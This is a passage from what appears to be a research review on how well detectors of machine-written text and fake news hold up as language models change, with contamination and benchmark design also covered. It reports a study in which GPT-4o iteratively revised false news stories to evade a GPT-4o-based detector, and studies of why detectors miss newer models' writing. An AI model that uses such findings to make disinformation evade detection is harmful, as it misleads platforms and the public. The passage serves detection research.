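The two collapses don't depend on RoBERTa or on the strict threshold. A much simpler detector that only compares word frequencies, trained on past versions, caught 4.4% of GPT-5's rewrites and 1.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. When Nakajima and Mizuno let RoBERTa flag 5% of human-written abstracts, its recall rose only to 57.9% for GPT-5 and 14.0% for Muse-Glimmer. They also tried two plainer prompts on 500 abstracts. When the prompt asked for improved clarity and coherence, a detector trained on GPT-5 caught 95.1% of GPT-5's rewrites, and one trained on GPT-5's predecessors caught 7.9%.

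The test was easier than real use in one respect, because the detectors were trained and tested on text from the same journal, whereas a platform's detector would have to handle many kinds of text. Four public detectors without this training missed more than two thirds of each version's rewrites. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) likewise found that trained detectors were nearly perfect on familiar data, but that none worked reliably when both the model and the subject area were new.

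### Measuring the change in vocabulary

To find out why some releases defeat a detector and others don't, Nakajima and Mizuno compared the versions' vocabularies. They calculated each word's share of all the words in a version's rewrites. Let *P*(*w*) be the share of word *w* for one version, *Q*(*w*) its share for another, and *M*(*w*) the average of the two. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P*(*w*) log₂[*P*(*w*)/*M*(*w*)] + ½ Σ *Q*(*w*) log₂[*Q*(*w*)/*M*(*w*)].

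The divergence is 0 if each word is equally frequent in both versions and 1 if the versions have no words in common. Suppose two versions use only "show" and "reveal". One uses each half the time, and the other uses "reveal" 90% of the time. Their average frequencies are 0.3 for "show" and 0.7 for "reveal", and the divergence is about 0.15.

For each of the 253 pairs of the 23 versions, the researchers trained a detector on each version, tested it on the other, and averaged the two recalls. The more the two versions' vocabularies diverged, the lower the average recall, with a rank correlation of −0.85, where −1 would mean that the two rankings are exact opposites. The correlation was still −0.79 after they allowed for the time between releases, so that time does not fully explain the link. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer were also the two versions whose vocabulary differed most from that of their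 nearest predecessor.

The correlation doesn't show that vocabulary causes the failures, since sentence structure or punctuation may change along with it. A platform could still have a new model rewrite a few thousand texts and compute the divergence as a quick check on whether to retest its detector. Two collapses are too few to show how large a divergence should prompt a retest.

### The price of covering every version

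One remedy is to train a separate detector for each version and flag a text if any of them flags it. With all 23 running together, this caught 98.6% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites and even more of every other version's. But the detectors' mistakes accumulate. If each one wrongly flagged 1% of human-written abstracts independently of the others, the share that at least one of them flagged would be

1 − 0.99²³ ≈ 20.6%.

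The mistakes partly overlapped, so the actual figure was 11.9%, or about one abstract in eight.

A single detector trained on a mixture of all 23 versions wrongly flagged only 0.8% of human-written abstracts. However, it missed 33.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, although the mixture included some of them, and training on more rewrites didn't solve the problem. When the researchers gave the 23 detectors stricter thresholds, so that together they wrongly flagged about 1% of human-written abstracts, the detectors missed 16.4% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. This is the best compromise of the three approaches, but it requires a new detector for every release.

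Nakajima and Mizuno also tested the commercial detector Pangram (version 3.3.2). It wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human-written abstracts and missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer. GPT-5's rewrites were thus easy for Pangram to detect, although they had defeated the detectors trained on earlier OpenAI models. Perhaps Pangram's developers had trained it on GPT-5's output in the year since that model's release, but the researchers had no access to the training data. Detectors change too, and Pangram retired this version on 30 September 2026, soon after the test.

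### How many flags are right

A drop in recall also makes the remaining flags less trustworthy. Let π be the share of texts that a machine wrote, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate. The share of flags that are right, or precision, is

π*r* / [π*r* + (1 − π)*f*].

Suppose 200 of 10,000 texts (2%) are machine-written and the other 9,800 are human-written. The table applies the recall and false positive rates from the abstracts to this mix.

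| Detector and generator | Recall | False positive rate | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up-to-date detector | 99% | 1% | 198 | 98 | 67% |
| Past versions only, GPT-5 | 26.6% | 1% | 53 | 98 | 35% |
| Past versions only, Muse-Glimmer | 3.8% | 1% | 8 | 98 | 7% |
| 23 detectors together, Muse-Glimmer | 98.6% | 11.9% | 197 | 1,166 | 14% |
| Pangram 3.3.2, Muse-Glimmer | 20% | 0.02% | 40 | 2 | 95% |

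When everyone switches to Muse-Glimmer, the detector trained on past versions flags 106 texts instead of 296, even though there is just as much machine-written text as before. People wrote nearly all of the texts it still flags. A platform that watched only the total number of flags might wrongly conclude that machine-written text had become rarer.

Pangram's failure would be harder to notice. Almost all its flags would be right, so anyone who checked them would be satisfied, yet it would have missed 160 of the 200 machine-written texts. (With only one wrong flag in 5,000, its false positive rate is uncertain. At the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, 0.11%, about 79% of its flags would be right.)

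A "right" flag here means only that a machine wrote the text, not that the text is false.

### Frontier models as detectors

Results from December 2026 look far better. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) used general-purpose language models as authorship detectors in *Frontier models need only one text*. They gave each model a single text and asked it who had written the prose and who had come up with the ideas. The models had no web access or examples to learn from.

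The test covered 36,427 documents from 24 datasets, including news, student essays, peer reviews and fiction. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1, a later version of Pangram than the one that failed on Muse-Glimmer, each caught about 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Gemini wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written English texts, and Pangram wrongly flagged none. At Gemini's rates, the platform with 200 machine-written texts in 10,000 would get 194 correct flags and about one false one.

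This ability is recent. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o classified the prose correctly 55% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-5.2 and 94% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. General-purpose models can also be cheaper than a specialised product. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol cost $27 per 1,000 documents, while Pangram cost $376 at its standard price.

The documents averaged 751 words, several times the length of a PNAS abstract, and a longer text gives a detector more evidence. Social media posts are much shorter than either, and detectors did badly on short disaster posts.

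Most of the datasets were public, so the models could have been trained on them. To check for this, Desai and colleagues tested the models on 1,000 news articles published after all the models' release dates. The frontier models' labels matched Pangram 4.1's on 93–98% of the articles, and the models flagged 0.5–5% of those that Pangram labelled human-written. But nobody had independently established who wrote the articles. If a newer model wrote one and both detectors labelled it human-written, that would count as agreement. The check makes memorisation a less likely explanation for the high scores, but it cannot measure how many machine-written articles the detectors missed.

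One co-author works at Pangram Labs, which sells Pangram. The main finding doesn't favor the company, since customers could get similar results from a general-purpose model for less money. The connection matters more for the news check, where Pangram supplied the labels.

The study also included texts with human ideas and AI prose, which are closer to the rewritten abstracts. The leading closed models correctly identified this prose as AI-written only 77–81% of the time, compared with 96–99% for fully AI-written texts. Some of the misses are understandable, because in some of these texts a model changed only about 2% of the words. Desai and colleagues did not score Pangram on this category because Pangram does not count such light edits as AI writing. The category matters to platforms because a propagandist can write a false story and have a model polish it.

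### Does the detector's age matter more than the generator's?

Desai and colleagues combined texts from many generators. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, separated the effect of a newer generator from that of a newer detector. They used 15 language models from three generations as both generators and detectors. Each model wrote 1,000 texts, mostly 150–300 words long, and then judged all 15 models' texts and 1,000 human-written ones. The columns for missed texts show the percentage of machine-written texts that the detectors judged to be human-written.

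| Detectors from | Missed, generators from 2023 to early 2024 | Missed, generators from 2024–25 | Missed, generators from 2026 | Human texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to early 2024 | 84.1 | 83.3 | 81.9 | 13.0 |
| 2024–25 | 39.9 | 39.6 | 48.1 | 36.5 |
| 2026 | 7.2 | 6.1 | 13.4 | 3.6 |

The share of AI-generated texts that go undetected depends far more on the detector's generation than on the generator's. Replacing the oldest detectors with the newest cuts that share by almost 70 percentage points or more, whichever generation of language model wrote the texts. Switching the generator changes it by less than nine points. However, the newest detectors still miss about twice as many texts by 2026 models as by models from 2024–25.

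Even the newest detectors would be poor filters on average. They wrongly flagged 3.6% of human-written texts and missed 13.4% of machine-written ones, so if 2% of texts were machine-written, only about one flag in three would be correct. Results varied widely between detectors, however, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was 99.2% accurate across all the generators. A platform can't solve the problem by asking each new model to detect its own writing, because Yuan and colleagues found that some models recognised their own texts better than those of their contemporaries, while others did worse.

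### How the findings fit together

The detectors that collapsed had been trained to distinguish human writing from the output of a few specific model versions. Frontier models weren't trained this way. Their training data presumably includes text from many language models, which lets them use more general signs of machine writing. The texts also differed. Nakajima and Mizuno used short rewrites of human work, while the 97% applies to longer texts written entirely by a machine. So a newly released model could defeat an older detector even if the best current detectors catch nearly all long AI-written articles. Nakajima and Mizuno didn't test Pangram 4.1 or a frontier model on Muse-Glimmer's abstracts, so their study doesn't show whether the better detectors would have avoided the collapse.

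A generator's release date is a poor guide to how hard its text is to detect. In *LLMTrace*, Tolstykh, Tsybina and colleagues (2025) tested detectors that mark which passages of a text are AI-written. One detector appeared to do better on newer generators, with F1 rising by about 0.11 per year of release. The researchers warn against taking this trend at face value, because the oldest generators were small open models that were scarce in the detector's training data, which may explain why it did badly on them.

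Yuan and colleagues' finding that 2026 models are harder to detect may have a similar explanation, since nobody outside the companies knows how much text from each generator was in the detecting models' training data. The same problem affects Pangram's results on the abstracts. Nakajima and Mizuno chose which versions went into the RoBERTa detectors' training data, so the two collapses they found are better evidence that a change of version can itself cause a detector to fail.

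Tolstykh and colleagues also removed all of one provider's models from the training data and tested a detector on one of them. F1 on the AI-written texts changed by about one point at most. This need not contradict the collapses, because the training data still contained models of a similar age from other providers. One of the test models was a version of Qwen that had learned from DeepSeek's output, so excluding DeepSeek's models did not exclude every model related to it. Nakajima and Mizuno also found that detection can carry over between companies. A detector trained on GPT-4o from November 2024 caught 99.5% of the rewrites by Meta's Llama 3.3, from the same month. Holding out one company's models therefore does not test whether a detector works on a new generation of models.

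Detectors that need no labelled examples can fail as well. In *EvoBench*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested 14 detectors on text from 29 versions of models in seven families, including news and social media posts. One, Fast-DetectGPT, scores a text by how predictable its words are to a fixed language model. Its AUROC was 0.91 on Claude 3 Haiku but 0.65 on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a newer version of the same company's small model released later the same year.

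Such drops are not typical. In *WAVEDETECT*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) used part of the EvoBench data to test Binoculars, another detector based on predictability. Its AUROC changed by at most 0.009 between versions of GPT-4 and by at most 0.08 between versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash. Yu and colleagues suggest training a detector on the first version of a model family so that it will recognise text from later versions. This might work if the updates are small, but in the abstracts study, a detector trained on GPT-4, the first OpenAI version tested, was useless on text from GPT-5 onward.

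A new model doesn't always write in a new style. Desai and colleagues asked three frontier models which company's model had written a text. The three models attributed at least 89% of the texts by the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 to Anthropic's Claude. This is probably because developers train some models on the output of others. A detector that recognises Claude may therefore also recognise a model that the detector's developers have never tested. Premise 4 is false as a general rule for authorship detectors, but it is often true of neighbouring versions and of models that write alike.

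### Consequences for style-based fake news detectors

The authorship results apply most directly to fake news detectors that use machine authorship as a shortcut, as Su, Zhuo and colleagues' detectors did. If a newer model's vocabulary differs from its predecessors' as much as GPT-5's did, such a detector could lose most of its recall on machine-written fakes. It would also stop flagging true news that the newer model had polished, so its score would improve on a test that used only true articles.

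Detectors that have learned some real difference between true and false articles may fail in a way that is easier to repair. Suppose a detector gives ChatGPT's true articles an average score of 40 and its fakes 60, and flags anything above 50. A newer model writes more soberly, so its true articles average 25 and its fakes 45. The fakes still tend to score higher, and AUROC could be unchanged, but at the old threshold the detector misses most of them. Lowering the threshold to 35 would restore the detector's performance, but the platform needs labelled articles by the new model to find the right value. If the two averages have instead moved closer together, changing the threshold won't restore performance. An authorship test cannot distinguish these cases, because it doesn't compare true and false articles.

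Writing style also differs between companies' models. Desai and colleagues had 34 models write news articles on given topics, and asked frontier models to explain how they recognised each company's work. According to these explanations, GPT's articles contain hedged claims and mention gaps in the evidence, while Gemini's contain dramatic adjectives and invented sources and quotations. A detector that associates emotional language with falsehood might therefore flag Gemini's accurate articles and pass GPT's false ones. This is a conjecture, because Desai and colleagues did not ask for false stories. An instruction to write soberly could also remove the difference.

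The GPT-5 result is a particular problem for GossipCop++ and PolitiFact++, whose machine-written articles are two years older than GPT-5. Even a detector trained on GPT-4's writing recognised almost nothing that GPT-5 and its successors wrote. A high score on these benchmarks is therefore not evidence that a detector can handle articles written by OpenAI's current models. The detector may well handle them if the signs of falsehood have changed less than the signs of machine authorship.

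A direct test would be to train a fake news detector on articles by older models and score it on true and false articles by 2026 models. The model turnover study, EvoBench, LLMTrace and the two studies of language models as detectors measure only authorship, so they don't test premise 4 for style-based fake news detectors.

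## Detectors that check claims against evidence

Fact-checker labels are easiest to justify for detectors that check an article's claims against evidence. If an article falsely reports that a bridge has collapsed, a photograph of the bridge still standing refutes it whether a person or an AI wrote it. "False" is therefore the right label, and a change of generator should affect these detectors less than others.

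If a detector extracts a claim *c* from a text, gathers evidence *E*, and bases its verdict only on *c* and *E*, then two texts that make the same claim get the same verdict, whatever their style. Real systems at best approximate this, because a language model usually reads the whole text and tone can change its verdict, as it did with GPT-3.5 on the CNN and tabloid rewrites. A new generator may also produce different claims, including ones that are harder to check, so premises 3 and 4 still matter.

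On a benchmark, checking is only one of four ways to get the label right:

| How the detector gets the label right | Would this work on a rumour from this morning? |
|---|---|
| It compares the claim with evidence | Yes, if evidence exists |
| It learned about the event or the verdict in training | No |
| It finds the fact-checker's verdict online | Only if the rumour repeats an old one |
| It recognises the kind of claim that is usually false | Only if the new falsehood is of that kind |

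### Why PolitiFact became easier and Snopes harder

For *Real-time Factuality Assessment from Adversarial Feedback*, Chen, Huang and Dhingra (2024) collected 9,244 PolitiFact items from June 2015 to August 2024 and 3,212 Snopes items from January 2016 to October 2024. They asked language models to rate the plausibility of each item and compared AUROC across years. GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, so it could not have included reports of later events.

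GPT-4o without search was almost perfect on older Snopes items but did worse on those from around or after its knowledge cutoff. One of the 2024 items is a false report that the television presenter Steve Harvey had died in an accident early that year. A model whose training data ends in 2023 has no information about whether he did. The decline suggests that the high scores on older items depended on memory, either of the events or of Snopes's verdicts.

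Adding Google results brought performance on recent Snopes items back to nearly perfect. This score doesn't show that the detector checked claims against evidence, because it would be the same whether the search returned evidence that Harvey was alive or the Snopes article that says the report is false.

On PolitiFact, the models did better on claims from later years, even those made after their knowledge cutoffs, so knowledge of events cannot explain the improvement. To check this, Chen and colleagues trained RoBERTa, which has far less world knowledge, on claims from 2015 and tested it on claims from 2016. Its AUROC was 0.680. When they trained it on claims from 2022 and tested it on claims from 2023 and 2024, its AUROC was 0.765, about the same as GPT-3.5's, although there were only about half as many training claims from 2022 as from 2015.

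The false claims had changed. Earlier ones were often exaggerations that a reader could check only by looking up a voting record or a budget. Recent ones were more sensational, such as the claim that Kamala Harris cast the deciding vote to hire 87,000 tax agents to go after people's tips. "False" ratings also became more common relative to "barely true" ones, which widened the gap between the classes. The trend persisted when the researchers removed the speaker or the date, or paraphrased the claims.

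PolitiFact's editors choose which claims to check, so the change may reflect their choices as much as politicians' behaviour. Either way, a detector can now do better on PolitiFact claims without checking more facts. Splitting the data chronologically made most of the earlier tests harder, but it would not reveal this problem because the newest PolitiFact claims are the easiest.

### When the search returns the verdict

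DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, show how much a retrieved verdict can help. They tested 15 models on about 6,000 PolitiFact claims with all six ratings. Without outside sources, standard models had macro F1 scores of roughly 0.1 to 0.3. They then gave each model summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, and each summary stated the verdict. GPT-4o reached about 0.9, and the average improvement across models was 233%.

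With the summaries, a model mainly had to find the right article and copy its rating. This is useful for claims that PolitiFact has already checked, because old rumours return and a language model can reword one in seconds. But the score of 0.9 does not measure how well the same system would handle a claim that nobody has checked.

Ordinary web search helped much less in the same study, even though PolitiFact's articles are online. Chen and colleagues likewise found that Google results raised GPT-4o's AUROC on LIAR only from 0.775 to 0.811. So the possibility of leakage doesn't show that it inflated a particular score, and researchers have to measure it for each dataset and search tool.

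Even when fact-checkers' websites are blocked, other pages published after a claim can reveal the answer. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, looked for such pages in AVeriTeC, a benchmark that pairs real claims with evidence from the web. Of the evidence they could date with some confidence, 18.8% was newer than the claim. A model was right 84.4% of the time when given all the evidence, and 78.2% when given only evidence from before the claim.

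Lu and Setiawan attribute about half of this difference (3.1 points) to hindsight. The rest arises because their date filter also discarded pages with no reliable date, which left many claims with little or no evidence. On a second benchmark, QuanTemp++, the filter made almost no difference, but only 4.1% of the evidence was newer than the claims. Lu and Setiawan also cite work by El Lahib and colleagues showing that search engines' own date filters let later pages through, so a tester can't rely on them alone.

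### How researchers measure contamination

Even without search, a model may have seen the test items in training. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) acknowledges that even recent fact-checking datasets predate the training cutoffs of the models it tests, and that the resulting leakage is hard to quantify. It therefore also tests each model without evidence. This shows how much of the score a model can achieve without evidence, but not whether it remembered the verdict, knew the facts or guessed from the wording.

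*TripleFact* (Xu and Yan, 2025) reports that contamination inflates performance by up to 23%. The figure comes from deliberately training GPT-4o mini on labelled test material, after which its score on claims from social media rose by 23 points, from 0.62 to 0.85. The same training added 12 points on a set of invented and real stories. These results show what contamination can do in a bad case, but they don't estimate how far it has inflated published scores on LIAR or FakeNewsNet.

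In another part of the study, Xu and Yan tested models as their developers had released them. They replaced the names in LIAR2, an expanded version of LIAR, with invented ones, so that a claim about Pfizer became a claim about "VaxGen". A model that had memorised verdicts should do worse on the altered claims. Llama 3 70B lost almost ten points of accuracy, but most models changed by less than four, and GPT-4o gained three. However, no model got more than 35% of the altered claims right, while random guessing among the six ratings would get about 17%. Because accuracy was low to begin with, it had little room to fall, so the test can rule out wholesale memorisation of LIAR2's ratings but not much else.

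Replacing names can also distort a claim's meaning. Lu and Setiawan had the model Qwen3-14B judge 2,554 AVeriTeC claims without evidence, then masked the names. The share of true claims it labelled correctly fell from 42% to 13%. Overall accuracy fell only from 71.0% to 67.8%, because most of the claims are false and the model now labelled nearly all claims false. In one example, it rated the claim that Russia had developed a vaccine against COVID-19 as certainly true and the masked version as certainly false. The masking software had mistaken COVID-19 for a person, so the masked version described a vaccine against a person, and the model was right to reject it.

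Lu and Setiawan also ran the test on an older model whose training data predated the outcomes. Its results moved in the opposite direction, which supports their view that memory explains part of the drop. A detector can legitimately use the fact that Russia developed a vaccine to judge an old claim, but that fact won't help it judge claims about the next vaccine.

*LiveFact* combines two effects of replacing names in one number. Let Δ be the drop in a model's score when invented names replace the real ones, and let the overturn rate be the share of claims on which its answer changes. The contamination indicator, called the SSA factor, is

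SSA factor = Δ × overturn rate × 100.

To test the formula, the researchers trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters on the benchmark's own claims and answers. Replacing the names then lowered its average score by 15.24 points and changed 33.99% of its answers, so the factor was

0.1524 × 0.3399 × 100 ≈ 5.18.

For a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, the factor was 0.08 before such training and 5.30 afterwards. The indicator clearly detects heavy contamination, but the score on renamed claims is still inflated. With the fullest evidence, the training raised Llama's accuracy from 50.2% to 96.5% on the original claims and from 48.5% to 82.7% on the renamed ones, a gain about three quarters as large. Llama may have recognised the rest of each sentence, or learned general differences between the benchmark's true and false claims.

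### True news with false details

Testing a model on events from after its training is the surest way to avoid contamination. Chen and colleagues took 431 NBC News stories from the first half of March 2024 and had GPT-4o introduce believable errors into copies of them. After they discarded invalid pairs, 402 true and 402 false stories remained. People with access to Google judged 99% of a sample of 100 correctly, so the errors were possible to detect.

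GPT-4o revised the false stories over several rounds to make them harder to catch for a detector that was also based on GPT-4o. The table shows that detector's AUROC on the first and last versions.

| Evidence available to GPT-4o | First version | Last version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.585 | 0.488 |
| Archive of news articles | 0.824 | 0.649 |
| Google search | 0.931 | 0.861 |

Both columns cover machine-altered stories, so the drop measures the effect of letting the generator adapt to the detector, not a difference between human and machine writing. The drop is largest with the news archive, the setup that the revisions targeted. With Google search, which was new to the generator, the detector lost only 7 points.

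Evidence made a much bigger difference than revision. Without it, GPT-4o performed close to chance even on the first versions. It also rated some true stories as implausible, including a report on Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s presidential campaign, because its training data didn't cover the events. On two older machine-written benchmarks, the same detector without evidence had an AUROC of 0.818 (GossipCop++) and 0.888 (PolitiFact++). A detector can therefore do well on those datasets without looking anything up, so they are poor tests of whether it can check claims against evidence. The comparison isn't exact, since a wholly invented article may be easier to recognise than a true one with a changed detail.

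A detector can reach the wrong verdict even with search results. One altered story moved Iran's parliamentary election from Friday to Saturday and gave the wrong cause for the 2022 protests. When the researchers asked the detector what was suspicious, it said the day was wrong, but its plausibility score for the story was still 9.17 out of 10.

A detector trained on this set could again use authorship as a shortcut, because journalists wrote every true story and GPT-4o altered every false one. The false stories are also longer, averaging 53 words compared with 41 for the true ones.

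### A benchmark made from last month's news

In LiveFact, a detector can't separate true claims from false ones by who wrote them, because OpenAI's o4-mini wrote both. The November 2025 edition contains 4,392 claims about 737 news events. About a third are real, a third fake and a third "ambiguous", meaning the news coverage was not enough to confirm or refute them. The researchers checked the claims by hand.

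Each model judges the claims using evidence that stops three days before the event made headlines, on the day itself, or three days later. The benchmark scores the answers against the claim's final label and against what a person could have concluded from the evidence available at that point. Under the second score, a true claim counts as ambiguous until evidence for it appears.

The researchers tested 22 models in all. The table shows accuracy for four of them, and for a program that always answers "ambiguous".

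| Model | Final label, 3 days before | Final label, same day | Final label, 3 days after | Label the evidence supports, 3 days before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 52.3 | 79.8 | 82.1 | 66.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.6 | 76.3 | 77.3 | 80.7 |
| GPT-4o | 48.8 | 72.3 | 74.0 | 74.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.9 | 69.0 | 69.8 | 23.7 |
| Always "ambiguous" | 34 | 34 | 34 | 84.2 |

Accuracy on the final label rose by 25 to 30 points once evidence about the event was available, which strongly suggests that the models use it. Three more days of coverage added little. GPT-5.2 mostly erred on the side of caution. Of 1,390 fake claims that the same-day evidence could refute, it accepted only three as real, called 147 ambiguous, and gave no answer to 83, apparently because of its safety restrictions.

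The last column shows a large difference between the models that the other columns do not. The evidence available before the event settles only 694 of the 4,392 claims. Llama 3.3 still called most claims real or fake, whereas GPT-5.2 usually answered "ambiguous" when the evidence was insufficient. GPT-5.2's accuracy of 80.7% is lower than always answering "ambiguous" would achieve, but its macro F1 was 64, compared with about 30 for that constant answer, so it also correctly labelled some of the claims that the evidence did settle.

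LiveFact is a limited test of checking claims against evidence. For copyright reasons, it stores only the titles, sources and dates of web pages, so models compare claims with headlines rather than full articles. The events were recent, but every claim contains patterns typical of o4-mini, which received separate instructions for each label. Its ambiguous claims often attribute a hidden motive to someone, for example by suggesting that a spacecraft's docking was timed to suit the television news.

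The scores from before the event suggest that such habits help models guess the labels. A model that got all 694 decidable claims right and guessed among three labels for the rest would be about 44% accurate on the final labels. The best model, gpt-oss-120b, reached 55.8%. The 12-point difference probably comes from how plausible the claims sound or from how o4-mini writes each kind of claim. A new edition with the same generator would have the same problem, and one with a different generator might change the scores even if the models checked facts equally well.

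### What it costs to check newer models' articles

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used more recent generators in *VEX-Bench*. They asked seven models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to write misleading articles on 60 topics, inventing some and basing others on real reports. Their total of 5,880 covers every combination of model, topic and method, including requests that the models refused. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with web search then fact-checked the articles.

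Writing an article cost 1.45 cents on average, and checking one cost 17.86 cents. At those prices, $100 worth of articles would cost about $1,230 to check. The ratio of checking cost to writing cost ranged from 3.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 169 for Grok-4.1-Fast, mainly because the price of writing varied so much between models. Checking cost between 15 and 22 cents whichever model wrote the article, which fits the best case fairly well. These similar costs don't show that the checks were equally accurate.

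Fact-checker labels are harder to apply to the articles based on real reports. About 96% of the claims in the originals had support, compared with 25% to 83% in the altered versions, depending on the method. A detector that judged articles by their share of supported claims would pass many of the altered versions at the upper end of that range.

Flagging every article with an unsupported claim would not work either. If a checker fails to find support for 4% of true claims, and its failures are independent, it will flag an accurate article with 12 claims

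1 − 0.96¹² ≈ 39%

of the time. The detector also has to decide which claims matter. LIAR cannot test this because each item is a single statement, and FakeNewsNet cannot because its label covers a whole article.

Wholly invented articles often combined real institutions with people who do not exist. A search will confirm that the institution is real, but finding no trace of the quoted expert is weaker evidence that the expert was invented, because many real people have little presence online.

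Huang and colleagues also had a language model rate how difficult each article looked to verify, before any checking. The study has no human-written articles or articles from older models for comparison, so it cannot show that falsehoods have become harder to verify.

None of these studies keeps the claims and evidence fixed while changing the generator, so the best case has not been tested directly. It is still a sound argument about what to label, and it has some indirect support. It is strongest for a single, explicit claim on which independent evidence already exists.

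### Claims that are too new to check

There may be no such evidence for the bridge rumour at eight in the morning. For 54% of the AVeriTeC claims they analysed, Lu and Setiawan found no evidence that they could date to before the claim. The true figure is probably lower, because some of those claims may have had earlier evidence on pages without a usable date. Even so, a moderator who acts within minutes will often have less evidence than a benchmark supplies.

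The correct verdict on a claim can also change. Lu and Setiawan note that Facebook removed posts saying that COVID-19 was manufactured in a laboratory, then allowed them again in May 2021, when the idea that the virus had escaped from a laboratory was attracting serious attention. A benchmark that used a later verdict could penalise a detector for judging the claim by the evidence of 2020 and reward one that had been trained on text from the later debate.

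When evidence is missing, a claim-checking detector should label the claim unverified. LIAR and FakeNewsNet have no such label, because fact-checkers usually publish a verdict once they have found enough evidence for one. Scoring detectors on such a dataset can reward guessing. Suppose two detectors are right about the same 80 of 100 claims and have no evidence on the other 20. The first labels those 20 unverified and scores 80%, while the second guesses true or false at random and scores about 90%. A platform that picked the higher score would get the detector that guesses.

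## How a benchmark can test detectors of AI-generated disinformation

A platform could also use the benchmarks only to rule detectors out, not to choose the best one. On this view, a fact-checked benchmark is at least a necessary test, because a detector that can't sort PolitiFact's old stories into true and false surely won't be able to sort new ones written by a language model.

The argument assumes that any detector that would work on the platform would also pass the benchmark. A perfect authorship detector is a counterexample. People wrote everything in the PolitiFact part of FakeNewsNet, so the detector would correctly flag nothing. Scored against the veracity labels, it would have an accuracy of 59% and a recall of zero.

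A detector of falsehood can also fail a benchmark and still be useful. The RoBERTa model that Su, Cardie and Nakov trained only on machine-written news would do badly on a benchmark of human writing, but a platform that already handles human-written rumours another way might still find it useful. A claim-checking detector can score lower for answering "unverified" when a dataset row gives too little context.

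Failure therefore counts against a detector only if the benchmark tests the property and kind of text that the platform cares about, and gives the detector enough information to answer. These conditions hold for a style-based detector meant to catch falsehoods written by both people and machines, so a bad score on an event-separated split is a good reason to reject it. But a necessary test is useful only if bad detectors fail it. Hardly any fail on ISOT, because a classifier can score almost perfectly there by recognising Reuters articles, as Verma showed.

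### Four versions of the same post

A more informative test changes one property of a text, keeps the others fixed and checks whether the detector's output changes as it should. CrisisFake, which Zhou and Zhan published in September 2026, does this for authorship. It starts from 3,000 human-written posts about nine disasters between 2012 and 2017 and contains four versions of each post.

| Version | Writer | Example |
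|---|---|---|
| Original | a person | "In Mexico the number of victims of an earthquake has grown up to 319" |
| Proofread | a person, with a model correcting only errors | "grown up to" becomes "grown to" |
| Factual | a model | "At least 319 people were killed by Mexico's earthquake, officials say" |
| Emotional | a model | the factual version, after the words "A worrying development:" |

For the factual version, the researchers reduced the original post to a card of facts, such as the type of disaster, the place and the number of deaths. Qwen2.5-7B, which they had trained to write realistic disaster posts, then wrote a new post from the card without access to the original wording. An authorship detector should label the first two versions one way and the last two the other way. The researchers trained classifiers and set thresholds on 42 other disasters, so no detector could benefit from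 earlier exposure to the event.

The fourteen configurations that scored close to chance, with AUROCs of 0.402 to 0.517, had not been trained on disaster posts. Ten were variants of Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, and in the other four a language model judged whether a person or a machine had written the post. Twelve of the fourteen ranked the human posts as slightly more machine-like than the machine-written ones. The researchers set thresholds meant to flag 5% of human posts, but the detector with the best recall flagged 5.5% of human posts and only 3.6% of machine-written ones.

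The matched versions also show what the detectors respond to. A machine wrote both the factual and the emotional posts, but Fast-DetectGPT, using the language model Gemma, caught about 90 of the 3,000 factual ones and only about 33 of the emotional ones. Proofreading changed the scores very little, but this is weak evidence that detectors tolerate it, because the proofreading model left 52% of the posts unchanged.

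### A good score from seven surface features

Training on disaster posts seemed to solve the problem in event-separated testing. Zhou and Zhan trained a simple classifier on the internal representation of each post from OSM-Det, a detector for social media posts whose own AUROC was 0.521. This calibrated classifier reached an AUROC of 0.817 on the nine test disasters, almost the same as the 0.819 it had on the disasters used to choose its settings.

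They then trained a second classifier on seven features instead of the wording: whether a post contained a retweet marker without a user name, a user mention, a hashtag, a link or a long dash, and its word and character counts. Finally, they removed the markers from all posts and retrained the first classifier. The table shows the AUROCs.

| Classifier | Original human posts against factual AI posts | All four versions |
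|---|---|---|
| Calibrated classifier | 0.733 | 0.817 |
| Seven surface features | 0.784 | 0.733 |
| Calibrated classifier, markers removed | 0.594 | 0.735 |

Counting words and looking for hashtags distinguished original posts from factual ones better than the calibrated classifier did. Removing the markers lowered that classifier's score from 0.733 to 0.594, which eliminated about 60% of its advantage over guessing (0.5).

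The clearest sign of machine writing was a retweet marker ("RT") without a user name, which appeared in 10.8% of the machine-written posts and almost none of the human ones. These markers were left behind when the researchers cleaned the data by deleting user names that the model had invented. Separating the events could not expose this shortcut, because the posts about every disaster went through the same cleaning.

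Some surface differences, such as the long dash in 21.3% of the emotional posts, may be real habits of language models. Removing them may therefore discard legitimate evidence, making 0.594 an underestimate of how well the wording reveals authorship. The figure could also be an overestimate, because the factual posts were still shorter than the originals. A platform can't safely rely on habits like the long dash, since anyone can tell a model to avoid them.

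CrisisFake is narrower than its name suggests because one small model, from a family released in 2024, wrote nearly all its machine text. GPT-5.6 Sol repaired posts that reviewers had flagged. In 7% of the units, the proofread human post and the factual machine post are identical, so the same text has both labels. The language models in the fourteen configurations had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the results don't show how well a frontier model would do on posts of about 15 words.

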